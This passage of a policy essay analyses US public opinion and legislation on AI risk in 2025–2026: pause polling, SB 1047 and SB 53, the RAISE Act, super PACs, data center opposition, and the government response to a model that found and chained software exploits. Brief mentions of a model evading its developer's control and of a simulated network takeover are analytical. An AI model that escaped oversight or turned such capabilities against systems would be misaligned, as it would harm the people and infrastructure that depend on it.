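The answer options may explain some of the variation. Most of these surveys ask only whether people support or oppose a pause, so someone who wants slower progress will probably say they support it. When Quinnipiac offered a separate option to slow down, more people chose it than chose a stop. Campaigners who cite two-thirds support for a pause may therefore be counting many people who would be satisfied with less.

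Support for safety rules is higher still and depends less on the exact question. Quinnipiac found that 86% supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development", while 9% were opposed. In the same poll, 81% thought safety was more important than staying at the forefront of innovation (International Business Times, *Almost Three In Four of Americans Fear AI Could Threaten Human Survival*, 2026). A year earlier, Gallup had found that 97% thought AI safety and security should be subject to rules, and 72% wanted independent experts to test AI systems.

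A figure like 97% doesn't mean much, because the question did not mention any downside. The Quinnipiac question is better because it named slower progress as a downside. Fox News asked about a different tradeoff in December 2025, and about eight in ten voters preferred careful development to rapid development that would keep the United States ahead of countries like China, according to Balara (2025), in *Voters say go slow on AI development*. Rivalry with China is among the most common arguments against regulation, but by this measure only about a fifth of voters accept it.

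Some of the evidence comes from groups with a stake in the answer. The Future of Life Institute, which organised the pause letter, found in a 2025 poll that 64% of respondents thought superhuman AI should wait until scientists agree it is safe and controllable, or should never be built. The independent polls found similar unease, so the institute's sponsorship probably did not create the result.

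### Liberals became more worried and conservatives did not

The average can hide a partisan split. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* compares how many liberals and conservatives were concerned about AI causing the end of humanity in 2023 and 2026. The last row of the table is invented.

| | Liberals | Conservatives | Gap (liberals minus conservatives) |
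|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 42% | 45% | −3 points |
| 2026 | 61% | 44% | +17 points |
| 2026, if conservatives had turned against the message | 45% | 28% | +17 points |

The gap between liberals and conservatives moved by 20 points, from −3 to +17, because liberal concern rose 19 points and conservative concern fell by one. This is polarisation, since people's politics now predict their answer much better than in 2023, but it came almost entirely from liberals becoming more concerned. In the invented case, the gap is just as wide, but conservative concern has collapsed and overall concern has fallen. In the real figures, overall concern would be up about nine points if the two groups were the same size.

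The figure for conservatives is less certain than it looks. If each survey included 300 conservatives, for example, chance could shift the change between the two years by about eight points either way, enough to hide a modest rise or fall. The 19-point rise among liberals is probably too large to be due to chance.

Conservatives saw the same advances in AI as liberals, so they might also have become more worried if something had not prevented it. A backlash that cancelled out a rise in worry would produce the same flat trend as no backlash and no rise, and the totals can't show which happened. Still, a nearly flat trend is not enough to support the claim that extinction warnings drove conservatives away.

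President Trump's posts in September 2026, which called fears of an AI takeover a hoax, cannot explain much of the gap. YouGov had published its comparison by September 15, so the posts had at most two weeks to affect the answers. The split also seems to have begun earlier. Republicans had been more likely than Democrats since 2021 to feel more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, but in a Pew Research Center survey in June 2025, 50% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats felt that way (*Both Republicans and Democrats are more concerned than excited about AI* (2026)). That question was not about extinction, and the difference could have disappeared because Republicans became less concerned.

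Other results from that period are mixed. Clearer Thinking found no statistically significant link between political alignment and overall concern about AI in data from October 2025. When YouGov asked in March 2026 about "a technology" causing the end of the human race, 46% of Democrats and 37% of Republicans were concerned.

Surveys after Trump's posts show a wide partisan gap, but many Republicans remained uneasy. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports that 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious in a survey from September 18 to 21. A few days later, 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans told AP-NORC that AI was developing too fast. Pollsters would have to repeat the question about the end of humanity to show whether the posts made conservatives less worried.

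In these September polls, the political divide was wider on AI in general than on extinction. In Politico's poll, 70% of Kamala Harris's voters and 60% of Trump's saw at least a moderate chance that AI would destroy humanity, a gap of 10 points. Roughly equal shares of both were almost certain it could. The gap was 22 points on whether AI is developing too fast and 24 on whether its risks are very serious. The comparison is rough because some pollsters grouped people by vote and others by party. But if talk of extinction were the main cause of the split, the extinction question would probably have shown the widest gap.

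The rise among liberals has several other possible explanations, none of which requires a backlash against the extinction message. Trump is a prominent supporter of the AI industry, and liberals may have come to distrust what he promotes. Warnings from AI executives also convinced liberals more than conservatives in the Engagious focus groups. Age could also matter, since young adults are on average more liberal. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) found that their concern kept rising, as did their worry about jobs, and Gallup (2026) found that the share of 18- to 29-year-olds who trusted businesses to use AI responsibly fell from 30% to 20% in a year.

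Majorities in both parties still support basic rules for AI. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (June 2026) reported that most likely voters in each party preferred mandatory safety standards to a deregulatory approach, and that 86% of likely voters overall wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems. Labow reports that similar shares of Democrats and Republicans thought keeping AI under human control should be a high priority for the government, but that they disagreed more about the environment and competition with other countries. The partisan gap on a pause falls somewhere in between, with 58% of Harris voters and 44% of Trump voters supporting one in Politico's poll.

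Gallup found that the share of Republican voters who trust businesses to use AI responsibly fell from 41% to 35% between 2025 and 2026, the largest drop of any political group. They are still more likely than other voters to trust businesses on this.

Fear of AI and views on how fast it should develop have therefore become somewhat partisan, and support for safety rules much less so. These opinions could become more partisan if more Republican politicians tell their voters that regulation is a Democratic cause.

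### Few people vote on it

In The Argument's poll, 27% of voters thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues. Of the 27%, more than nine in ten (25% of all voters) left AI out of their top two.

This makes little sense if people mean what they say. Jain and his colleague Kobe Yank-Jacobs argued that the danger stays theoretical to voters until they see AI affecting their own lives, and that a crisis could quickly change its priority. Some respondents may also have agreed that extinction was likely without thinking about it much. Agreeing takes no effort, and in the experiment by Battiston and colleagues, most people who said they would sign a petition never did.

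Others may believe the danger is real but think they can do nothing about it. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, talked to the Associated Press about *Terminator* and then said of AI, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it." His main worry was that self-driving trucks would take his job (Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*).

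To affect an election, AI also has to give voters a reason to prefer one candidate. Few saw a large difference between the parties in 2026. The Washington Times (2026) reported that voters in an NBC News poll in late February and early March did not trust either party to handle AI adequately, although 57% thought its risks outweighed its benefits. When Fox News (2026) asked 1,001 registered voters in April which party would handle AI better, 51% chose the Democrats and 46% the Republicans, a difference within the margin of error. By late September, 23% of adults in the AP-NORC poll trusted the Democrats more, 21% trusted the Republicans more and 39% trusted neither. Although 67% disapproved of Trump's handling of AI, the Democrats had not gained a clear advantage.

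A rough calculation suggests that AI would decide only a very close race. Suppose 6% of voters put AI among their top two issues and, as in the AP-NORC poll, 44% of those trust one party more than the other on it. That is 2.6% of the electorate, and most of them would probably trust the party they already support. If a quarter of that 2.6% changed their vote over AI, the issue would move about 0.7% of votes. The 6% dates from before the September warnings, and the share may have risen since.

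The September surveys measured how worried people were about AI much better than whether it mattered more to them than prices or health care. Ortutay and Sanders reported in October that data centers had become prominent in major midterm races. This suggests that candidates thought data centers were worth discussing, but that issue concerns local buildings more than human extinction. It is still unclear how many votes fear of AI changed in November.

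## Did bills and campaigns about concrete harms escape the backlash?

Companies and legislators were fighting over AI rules long before many voters cared about them. If talk of extinction caused the hostility, bills about discrimination or children should have met less opposition than bills about catastrophe. California considered both kinds in 2024 and 2025, and the same governor signed or vetoed most of them.

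### SB 1047 and its "doomer" sponsors

SB 1047, which state senator Scott Wiener introduced in 2024, was about disasters rather than extinction. According to Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047*, it covered models that cost at least $100 million and took 10^26 calculations to train, and versions that another company had spent at least $10 million modifying. Developers would have had to guard against mass casualties or $500 million in damage from causes such as biological weapons, cyberattacks on infrastructure, or serious crimes that an AI committed with little human supervision. They would have needed a written safety plan, outside audits and a way to shut the model down.

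The bill's co-sponsors included the lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety. Its senior policy counsel, Nathan Calvin, told KQED that nobody had to find "AI-terminator-wakes-up-and-kills-everyone scenarios" plausible to support the bill. He talked instead about security threats from hackers, foreign states and bioweapons.

Opponents brought extinction back into the argument by talking about the bill's sponsors. The center had published the extinction statement the year before. Ball wrote in *The Forces Behind Scott Wiener's Steadfast Defense of SB 1047* that the center's director, Dan Hendrycks, had drafted the bill "in all but name" and that effective altruists had created a "doomer echo chamber". Ball also pointed out that Hendrycks had co-founded a startup that might sell compliance services if the bill passed, though Hendrycks later said he would divest. Fortune (2024) reported that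 Garry Tan, who runs the startup investor Y Combinator, answered a list of the bill's supporters with "EA just doing EA things".

Careful wording did little to protect SB 1047 because opponents already knew who was behind it. This fits the messenger explanation, but the sponsors were known partly for their earlier extinction warnings. Warning about extinction may therefore hurt a group's later bills, even if those bills don't mention it.

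The more detailed objections were about what the bill would do. Ball thought it would gradually kill open-source AI, because developers would be liable for crimes that strangers committed with freely available models. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (2024) told Wiener that the bill would hinder investment and weaken America's lead in technology. It also claimed that developers would have to prove their models couldn't possibly be used for dangerous purposes. Lovely showed in *Lies and deception* that this was false, since the bill required only "reasonable assurance" and later reasonable care. Pluribus News reported that opponents outnumbered supporters by more than three to one in a tally by the state senate's staff. The opponents included several prominent Democrats in Congress, among them Nancy Pelosi.

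Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting. He objected mainly that the bill regulated models by their size and cost. He wrote that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous, while a large model would face strict rules even when it did something trivial. He also wanted rules with a better basis in evidence.

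### What changed before SB 53 and the RAISE Act

Exactly a year later, Newsom signed SB 53, which also applies only to models trained with more than 10^26 calculations. So his objection to regulating by size can't have been decisive.

Wiener, who wrote both bills, also kept catastrophe as a subject in SB 53, which addresses incidents that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The causes it lists include a model evading its developer's control, which is how most accounts of an AI takeover begin.

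The new bill, SB 53, was much easier to comply with than SB 1047. Companies must publish their safety plans, report serious incidents to the state and not retaliate against whistleblowers, but they don't need outside audits or a shutdown switch. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. Under SB 1047, a developer could have been fined up to 10% of what it spent on computing power to train the model for a first violation that caused harm, or $50 million for a model that took $500 million of computing power.

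Other things had changed as well. Newsom had asked a group of experts for advice, and they recommended more transparency. Anthropic endorsed SB 53, after only tentatively supporting an amended SB 1047. The Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm was no longer a sponsor, so opponents had a less convenient target. Even Ball credited the drafters of SB 53 with some restraint. But some hostility remained. While the bill was being debated, OpenAI subpoenaed the private messages of Calvin, who had moved to the advocacy group Encode. The company said it wanted to know whether Elon Musk was behind its critics.

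New York's RAISE Act provides a cleaner comparison because its sponsor and subject stayed the same while its contents changed. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred companies from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of killing or seriously injuring at least 100 people or causing at least $1 billion in damage. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December only after negotiating changes that removed the ban, cut the fines and brought the law close to SB 53. Newsday reported that the industry super PAC Leading the Future opposed the original but accepted the weaker version. Both versions were about catastrophe, so the weaker rules explain the super PAC's change of position better than the subject does.

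Bills about concrete harms also met industry opposition. In 2024, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a Democrat in the California Assembly, proposed a ban on discriminatory AI in housing, finance, insurance and health care. Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI lobbied against it, according to KQED, and she withdrew it after a committee narrowed it to employment. In 2025 she wrote AB 1064, which would have barred companies from offering children companion chatbots that could foreseeably encourage self-harm or sexual conversations. Technology trade groups also campaigned against it. Two weeks after signing SB 53, Newsom vetoed AB 1064 because he feared it would amount to a ban on children using chatbots. The same day, he signed SB 243, a milder bill about the same products.

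| Bill | Harm | Main demand on companies | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| AB 2930, California, 2024 | Discrimination | Stop using discriminatory AI in key industries | The author withdrew it |
| SB 1047, California, 2024 | Catastrophe | Prevent disasters, hire auditors and risk large penalties | Newsom vetoed it |
| SB 53, California, 2025 | Catastrophe | Publish safety plans and report serious incidents | Newsom signed it |
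| AB 1064, California, 2025 | Injury to children | Keep chatbots that could do certain harms away from minors | Newsom vetoed it |
| SB 243, California, 2025 | Injury to children | Adopt suicide-prevention measures and remind children that they are talking to a machine | Newsom signed it |
| RAISE Act, New York, 2025 | Catastrophe | Publish safety plans and report serious incidents, after amendments | Hochul signed it |

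Governors rejected strict bills and signed mild ones, whether the bills addressed catastrophic risks or harms to children. This pattern is based on only six bills, and I have left out dozens of others that might complicate it.

### Leading the Future and the race in Manhattan

Leading the Future launched in August 2025 with about $100 million, more than two years after the extinction statement but only weeks before Newsom signed SB 53. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz have given it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife are among its biggest donors (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). The group supports light regulation and a single set of national rules that overrides state laws.

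Adam Kovacevich, who runs a technology trade group, thought Anthropic's support for state AI laws had prompted the whole effort. Without it, he said, "I don't think any of this would have happened necessarily" (Rogelberg 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*). That is one lobbyist's opinion, but the timing supports it, since the large sums arrived when states were close to passing laws.

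The super PAC's first major target was Alex Bores, the state assemblyman who sponsored the RAISE Act and was running for Congress in Manhattan. Bores (2026) recalls learning in November 2025 that he was its "number-one enemy" and, three weeks later, that it would spend at least $10 million against him.

Its attack ads gave voters a different reason to dislike Bores. One $326,000 ad accused him of making money from technology for ICE while working at the data company Palantir. Bores said he never worked on the ICE contract. In a statement about the ad, the super PAC's co-leader Josh Vlasto accused him of trying to please his "ideologically motivated doomer supporters", according to City & State's *Alex Bores vs. AI in NY-12* (2026). In a Texas primary, another arm of the network spent about $372,000 on an ad that called the candidate it backed a "MAGA warrior". The Texas Tribune (2026) noted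 that the ad did not explicitly mention AI, only technology investment to "defeat China".

The network targeted doomers more directly online. In June 2026, its nonprofit arm admitted that an outside vendor ran two anonymous Twitter accounts, one called DoomersAreDumb and the other posing as an anti-AI activist called Jonathan Doomer. MINT Research's *AI Buildout and Political Power* reports that the fake activist answered one warning about AI with a meme of an assault rifle, while DoomersAreDumb mocked him. The nonprofit described both as parody accounts.

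A television ad would have been an obvious place to attack Bores's association with extinction warnings if it had been a serious weakness with voters. The super PAC apparently thought that attacking him over ICE would do more damage in a heavily Democratic district. Few voters there may have known what "doomer" meant.

Groups that wanted stronger AI rules, including Anthropic-backed Public First Action, spent about $19 million supporting Bores, while the super PAC Leading the Future spent about $8 million against him. He lost the June primary to Micah Lasher by 39% to 35% with most of the votes counted, according to the Washington Examiner's *Micah Lasher wins Democratic primary to succeed Jerry Nadler* (2026). But Lasher had co-sponsored the RAISE Act, supported a moratorium on data centers and promised to pursue much the same AI agenda. He also had $10 million of support from former mayor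 Michael Bloomberg, so it is hard to credit Leading the Future with Bores's defeat.

The attacks may even have helped Bores. Calvin told Axios (*AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail*, 2026) that Bores had been polling in single digits before Leading the Future got involved. However, Calvin was on Bores's side, and the $19 million of advertising supporting Bores could also have raised his numbers.

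Public First Action avoided the subject of extinction in at least some of its ads. Axios' *Super PACs hunt for the ideal AI candidate* (2026) describes Public First Action's first ad in Tennessee, which praised Senator Marsha Blackburn's Kids Online Safety Act, and a related group's ads in Nebraska about keeping AI chips from foreign adversaries. Both sides seem to have concluded that other subjects would win more votes.

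After the Manhattan race, the AI super PACs became more cautious. In late October, Sledge (2026) calculated in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general election races. The largest amount spent on such a race supported Darline Graham, a Republican running for the Senate in South Carolina, who lost to an opponent who called her "Data Center Darline." Her loss may not reflect voters' views on AI policy, because Stan reports that most Republicans backed by AI money in the closest races lost, whichever side of the industry supported them.

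### Children and the Senate's 99-1 vote

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. Parents were already campaigning against companion chatbots. Megan Garcia, whose 14-year-old son had killed himself after long conversations with a chatbot, was suing its maker, Character.AI. She and several child-safety groups opposed the ban on state enforcement.

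Blackburn, a Republican, first negotiated a compromise with Senator Ted Cruz, the ban's main supporter in the Senate. The compromise would have shortened the ban to five years and exempted laws on child safety and the use of artists' voices and likenesses. Critics warned that the exemptions were too weak, because even an exempt law could not place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI. Blackburn abandoned the deal, saying that the ban could let technology companies exploit children, artists and conservatives. On July 1 the Senate voted 99-1 for her amendment to remove the ban.

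Child safety mattered to this result, but so did other causes. Forty state attorneys general from both parties opposed the ban, and 17 Republican governors objected to losing their states' powers. Musicians wanted to protect their voices, and AI safety groups wanted to protect bills like the RAISE Act. The margin also overstates opposition to the ban, since Cruz himself voted to remove it once it was clear he had lost.

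In helping to defeat the ban, people who cared about children and songwriters also helped save the first American state laws on AI catastrophe, though they may not have intended to. Newsom signed SB 53 three months after the vote, and Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December. Neither state could have enforced its law if the ban had survived in its original form.

Supporters of a national rule tried again that autumn by seeking to attach it to the annual defense bill, but failed. On December 11, President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatening to withhold some broadband money from states that kept them. He also asked his advisers to draft a federal law that would override state rules, except those on child safety and data centers. The order made no such exception for laws on catastrophic risk.

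This is some of the clearest evidence that framing a law around concrete harms protects it politically. It also shows how easily opponents can meet the parents' demands and leave the AI safety groups to fight alone.

Addressing concrete harms did not fully protect bills from the backlash. Early in 2026 the White House pressured Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator in Utah, to drop an AI transparency bill that included child-protection plans. Fiefia criticised AI super PACs in his campaign and won his race for the state senate that June, according to Axios. In Florida, the Republican frontrunner for governor, Byron Donalds, also disagreed with Trump about overriding state laws.

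In June 2026, two members of the House, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, released a draft federal AI safety bill. It would require frontier AI developers to hire licensed auditors to assess whether their precautions against catastrophe are adequate, which is more than SB 53 requires. In return, states could not enforce laws on the development of AI models for three years, though they could still regulate how companies deploy them. Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* called it the most serious AI safety bill so far, but reported that several AI safety groups opposed it. Critics worried that the wording might also block some child-safety laws. House Democrats were reluctant to give Republicans a victory before the midterms, and Republican leaders were reportedly skeptical too.

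AI companies sometimes join campaigns about children rather than fight them, and those that join may want milder demands. In April 2026, the CAIS newsletter reported that OpenAI had organised a child-safety coalition and had listed as partners several groups that did not know the company was involved.

### The revolt against data centers

Opposition to data centers has been far more effective at stopping companies from building than any campaign about extinction. Local opponents blocked or delayed at least 75 projects worth roughly $130 billion in the first quarter of 2026, according to Data Center Watch figures that Lichtenberg cites. Several trackers showed public opinion turning against data centers in February and March. By July, 70% of registered voters in a Fox News poll opposed a data center in their community.

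People's reasons for opposing data centers were mostly practical. *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message* (Betz, 2026) lists electricity costs, land use and local control. MINT Research reports that the essayist Azeem Azhar argued AI companies' own talk of catastrophe had helped fuel the opposition. That may be true of some opponents, but opinion turned months before the extinction warnings of September.

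Governors Greg Abbott of Texas, a Republican, and Josh Shapiro of Pennsylvania, a Democrat, had welcomed the industry but moved to restrict it that summer. Shapiro's order of August 18 made state permit reviews depend on prior local approval and banned nondisclosure agreements. Governor JB Pritzker of Illinois, also a Democrat, paused new tax incentives. The Senate Republicans' campaign organisation privately warned AI companies that anger over data centers threatened Senator Jon Husted's seat in Ohio. Husted lost in November to Sherrod Brown, who had called him "the face of data centers", though the economy and many other issues also figured in the race.

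Local ballot measures are better evidence, because voters were deciding about data centers alone. *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026) found that voters backed restrictions or bans in 40 of 41 measures across ten states on November 3. More than half of these were in Ohio, where several passed with more than 70% of the vote. *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026) notes that the incoming governors of Georgia and Maine had both called for a pause on construction. The places that voted were not a random sample of the country, since residents usually have to be angry already to get a measure on the ballot.

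The movement has met plenty of hostility. An affiliate of Leading the Future advertised heavily in Ohio. Labor unions, whose members build data centers, helped defeat restrictions in Illinois, Colorado, Maine and Pennsylvania. Members of a House committee suspected China of fueling the opposition and asked the White House to investigate. The suggestion that protesters were serving somebody else's interests resembled the one critics made with the phrase "Doomer Industrial Complex", but it didn't depend on the word "doomer".

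### A wider coalition, but for what?

Warnings about children and electricity bills won support from Republican governors, parents and rural voters, many of whom might never have joined a campaign about superintelligence. Messages about jobs and children also ranked highest. But technology companies fought strict rules on discrimination and chatbots too, and unions and industry groups fought limits on data centers. The choice of message seems to have affected who supported a rule more than whether the companies opposed it.

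Much of what the wider coalition won has little to do with catastrophic risk. Having a chatbot remind teenagers that it is a machine does not make it less able to help someone design a virus. In November 2025, Character.AI stopped under-18s from having open-ended conversations with its chatbots. This may well protect children, but it does not make frontier models easier to control.

Limits on data centers are more relevant, since companies need enormous amounts of computing power to train frontier models. But if 40 towns refuse a data center and one accepts, the company can still build its model, though it may pay more and wait longer. Delay could give safety researchers more time, but only if enough projects are delayed at once. A ban in one state may also just move construction to another state or abroad.

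In March 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed a bill that addressed both concrete harms and extinction risk. It would halt the construction of AI data centers until Congress passed several other laws. One of these would require the government to review AI products before release, including for threats to the future of humanity. Others would protect workers and limit the effects of data centers on utility bills and the environment. People who care only about electricity prices could therefore support the same moratorium as people who fear extinction.

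Politicians have so far been much more willing to adopt the local half of that program. In August, Axios asked nearly 20 possible Democratic candidates for president in 2028 whether they supported Sanders's separate call for AI companies to halt development. None endorsed it, and about half did not reply. Representative Ro Khanna, who did reply, supported pausing data center construction in Pennsylvania, Michigan and Wisconsin.

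## How Washington answered security warnings and extinction warnings

Reactions to security and extinction warnings are hard to compare when different politicians received them. Donald Trump's second administration allows a somewhat fairer comparison because the same officials heard both in 2026. In April they learned that an AI model could break into some of the world's most important software. In September AI researchers told the public that the technology could kill everyone within years. Trump eventually responded to the first warning with an order on government testing of the most capable models, and he called the second a hoax.

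### Two governments drop the word "safety"

President Biden had ordered AI companies to test new models for safety and share the results with the government before release. Trump revoked that order on his first day back in office, according to Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*.

Three weeks later, on February 11, 2025, Vice President JD Vance addressed an international AI summit in Paris. He said he had come to talk about "AI opportunity", not AI safety, which had been the subject of an earlier summit (The Spectator's *JD Vance’s full speech on AI and the EU*). He said nobody would win the future of AI "by hand-wringing about safety". The Washington Times (2025) reported that he expected the winners to be those who built power plants and chip factories. Vance also suggested that companies asking for regulation might be trying to crush their future competitors.

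Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute that same week, on February 14. The institute tests frontier models for the government. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* lists its priorities as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, and crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse. The institute would not focus on "bias or freedom of speech". Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, said its work "won't change", and its chair said it had concentrated on security from the start.

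Kyle kept talking about AI that escapes human control. Ten days after the renaming, he told Parliament that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from people who misuse them, according to Parallel Parliament (2025), a website that republishes debates. Loss of control therefore stayed on the British agenda under the new name, and people who feared it had less reason to complain than people who worried about biased algorithms.

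In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the American AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* (2025) reports that it would still evaluate models through voluntary agreements with companies and would also represent the United States against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" abroad. According to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Safety Institute Renamed Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025), Lutnick wanted it to focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons."

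These changes look like a success for security framing, since both offices survived and went on testing models. But Lutnick distrusted security as a reason for regulation, complaining that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". Appeals to security did not persuade the administration to add any oversight in 2025, and it took a demonstration to change that.

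### What Claude Mythos could do

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026, and said it did not plan to release it to the general public. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that over the previous few weeks the model had found thousands of serious flaws unknown to the software's developers, including some in every major operating system and every major web browser. The model found nearly all of them without human guidance, and often wrote an exploit, which is code that uses a flaw to attack a system.

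One flaw had existed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security. It let an attacker crash any machine running the system just by connecting to it. Another was in FFmpeg, which many programs use to handle video. Automated testing tools had run the faulty line of code five million times without detecting the problem. The model also combined several flaws in Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, to let someone with an ordinary user account take complete control of a machine. Combining flaws this way is especially worrying because each one may look minor to the people deciding what to repair first.

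Anthropic let 11 launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and more than 40 other organisations use the model to fix their software before attackers had similar tools. It expected other developers to build such models soon.

A company that sells AI has an interest in making its models sound powerful, so outside tests were important. Britain's renamed AI Security Institute describes one in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. It had built a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to attack, from the first scouting to a complete takeover, and estimated that a human would need 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in three of its ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model. It also succeeded at 73% of expert-level hacking exercises. No model had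 completed any exercise at that level before April 2025.

The simulated network was an easy target because nobody was defending it and the model was not penalised for setting off alarms. The institute concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended systems once it had access to the network, but could not say whether it would defeat good defences. The model also failed to complete a second simulation, of an industrial control system.

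Sceptics also pointed to OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* notes that it did about as well as Mythos on a range of hacking benchmarks, yet its launch led to no catastrophe. This is a reason to doubt the most alarming predictions. But in May OpenAI was still limiting GPT-5.5 to approved partners, so the lack of a disaster did not show what would happen if anybody could use it. And if a second company had matched Mythos so quickly, the government could not rely on the first company's caution.

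This could worry officials whether or not they accepted a theory about superintelligence, because government agencies, banks and power companies use the same software as everyone else. The National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign communications and protects American military networks, was soon using Mythos to look for flaws in Microsoft products. The White House opposed Anthropic's plan to expand access to Mythos from about 50 companies to 120, partly on security grounds.

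This happened while the administration was fighting Anthropic. The company had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for every lawful purpose, and the government had tried to designate it a "supply chain risk". Platformer describes some officials working to remove Anthropic's models from the government while others worked to give agencies more access to them. The administration acted on the company's warning despite disliking the company, probably because officials could check the claim themselves.

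### The order Trump refused, then signed

In May 2026 the New York Times reported that the White House was considering a formal government review of new models before release, similar to the Biden policy it had abolished. Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to give CAISI early access to their models. The administration then drafted an executive order that would let companies voluntarily submit their most advanced models to national security agencies up to 90 days before release.

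Anthropic and OpenAI indicated that they supported the plan, according to *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* (Kahn, 2026). So did some of the president's most loyal followers. Steve Bannon and more than 60 others signed an open letter, organised by the conservative group Humans First, urging Trump to test and approve powerful models before their release. This went further than the draft order, which gave the government no power to approve models. The Future of Life Institute published a poll in which 79% of Republican voters favoured government tests before release and 87% wanted the government to be able to block models that threatened national security. The institute campaigns for such rules, but the result fits with independent polls on safety standards.

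Officials disagreed about who should run the tests. The Commerce Department wanted to keep the job at CAISI, intelligence agencies also wanted it, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was leading much of the response to Mythos. Kevin Hassett, the president's chief economic adviser, suggested a licensing system like the one for new drugs. Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, rebuked him publicly, saying the president was not "in the business of picking winners and losers".

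The strongest opposition came from technology investors and executives. David Sacks, who had stepped down as the White House's AI adviser in March, attended briefings on the order and reportedly said he would not oppose it. He then called Trump to warn that voluntary tests would work like a licence, and that a later administration could easily make them compulsory. Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg, who both run companies that build advanced models, also spoke to Trump. Trump cancelled the signing on May 21, when executives were already travelling to Washington for it. He said he did not want to get in the way of America's lead over China.

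Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026) quotes an unnamed source who said that Trump "just hates regulation" and that the order was "just something doomers wanted". The draft was about hackers and critical infrastructure. Companies could ignore it without penalty, and Bannon's allies wanted something stricter. If opponents could still dismiss it as a doomer project, presenting AI risks as security threats offers little protection from the label. This was only one source's remark, but Sacks's objections to the order would have been the same whatever danger had prompted it.

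Wiles, Bessent and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, revived the order, according to Transformer, and Trump signed it in private on June 2. The main change was to give the government models up to 30 days early instead of 90. Some people in the industry had wanted 14. Sean Cooksey, formerly Vance's counsel and now at a lobbying firm, thought the signed version was otherwise practically the same. He wrote in BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) that Sacks had perhaps won the battle over delay but "lost the war".

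The text of the order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, sets up a process with four steps:

1. Agencies develop a classified set of tests for hacking ability, and the director of the NSA decides which models score high enough to count as "covered frontier models".
2. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is working on is likely to qualify.
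3. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing the model with other trusted partners.
4. The developer and the government choose those partners together, so that operators of critical infrastructure can strengthen their defences before a wider release.

Agencies had 60 days to set this up. They also had to create a clearinghouse where companies and the government would share newly found software flaws and distribute fixes. The order may not be used to create a mandatory licence or permit for releasing a model.

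These measures were modest, but they were a real change for an administration that had dismissed worries about safety 16 months earlier. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) called them the administration's first direct engagement with testing frontier models before release. Even Dean Ball, who had opposed California's SB 1047 and also thought this order was a mistake, called it a "fairly major win for the safety contingent".

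### From a resignation to a "hoax" in six days

On September 8, Jacob Coxon announced on Twitter that he was resigning from Anthropic. He accused the company and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives" in a race to build superintelligence that could improve itself. He added that AI developers "earnestly believe" the technology could kill everyone by the end of the decade.

Coxon was not a famous scientist, and he had spent about three years at the two companies, only four months of them at Anthropic. But it was difficult to dismiss his warning as marketing. *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley* (Constantin, 2026) reported that he told Axios he had left two months before his shares would have vested, so he had nothing to gain from "juicing up" the company's value.

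Coxon's post had passed 150 million views by September 10. When Jan Leike left OpenAI in May 2024 with a similar complaint about safety, his post got 6.1 million views. Mrinank Sharma resigned from Anthropic in February 2026, warning that "the world is in peril", and reached about a million people in two days. Lichtenberg doubts that Coxon's argument explains the difference. Public opinion turned against data centers between Sharma's resignation and Coxon's, and by September 77% of Americans in a Reuters/Ipsos survey were worried about rising electricity prices. People who were angry at the industry may have been more willing to believe the worst about it. Chance may also have helped, since posts that spread early tend to keep spreading.

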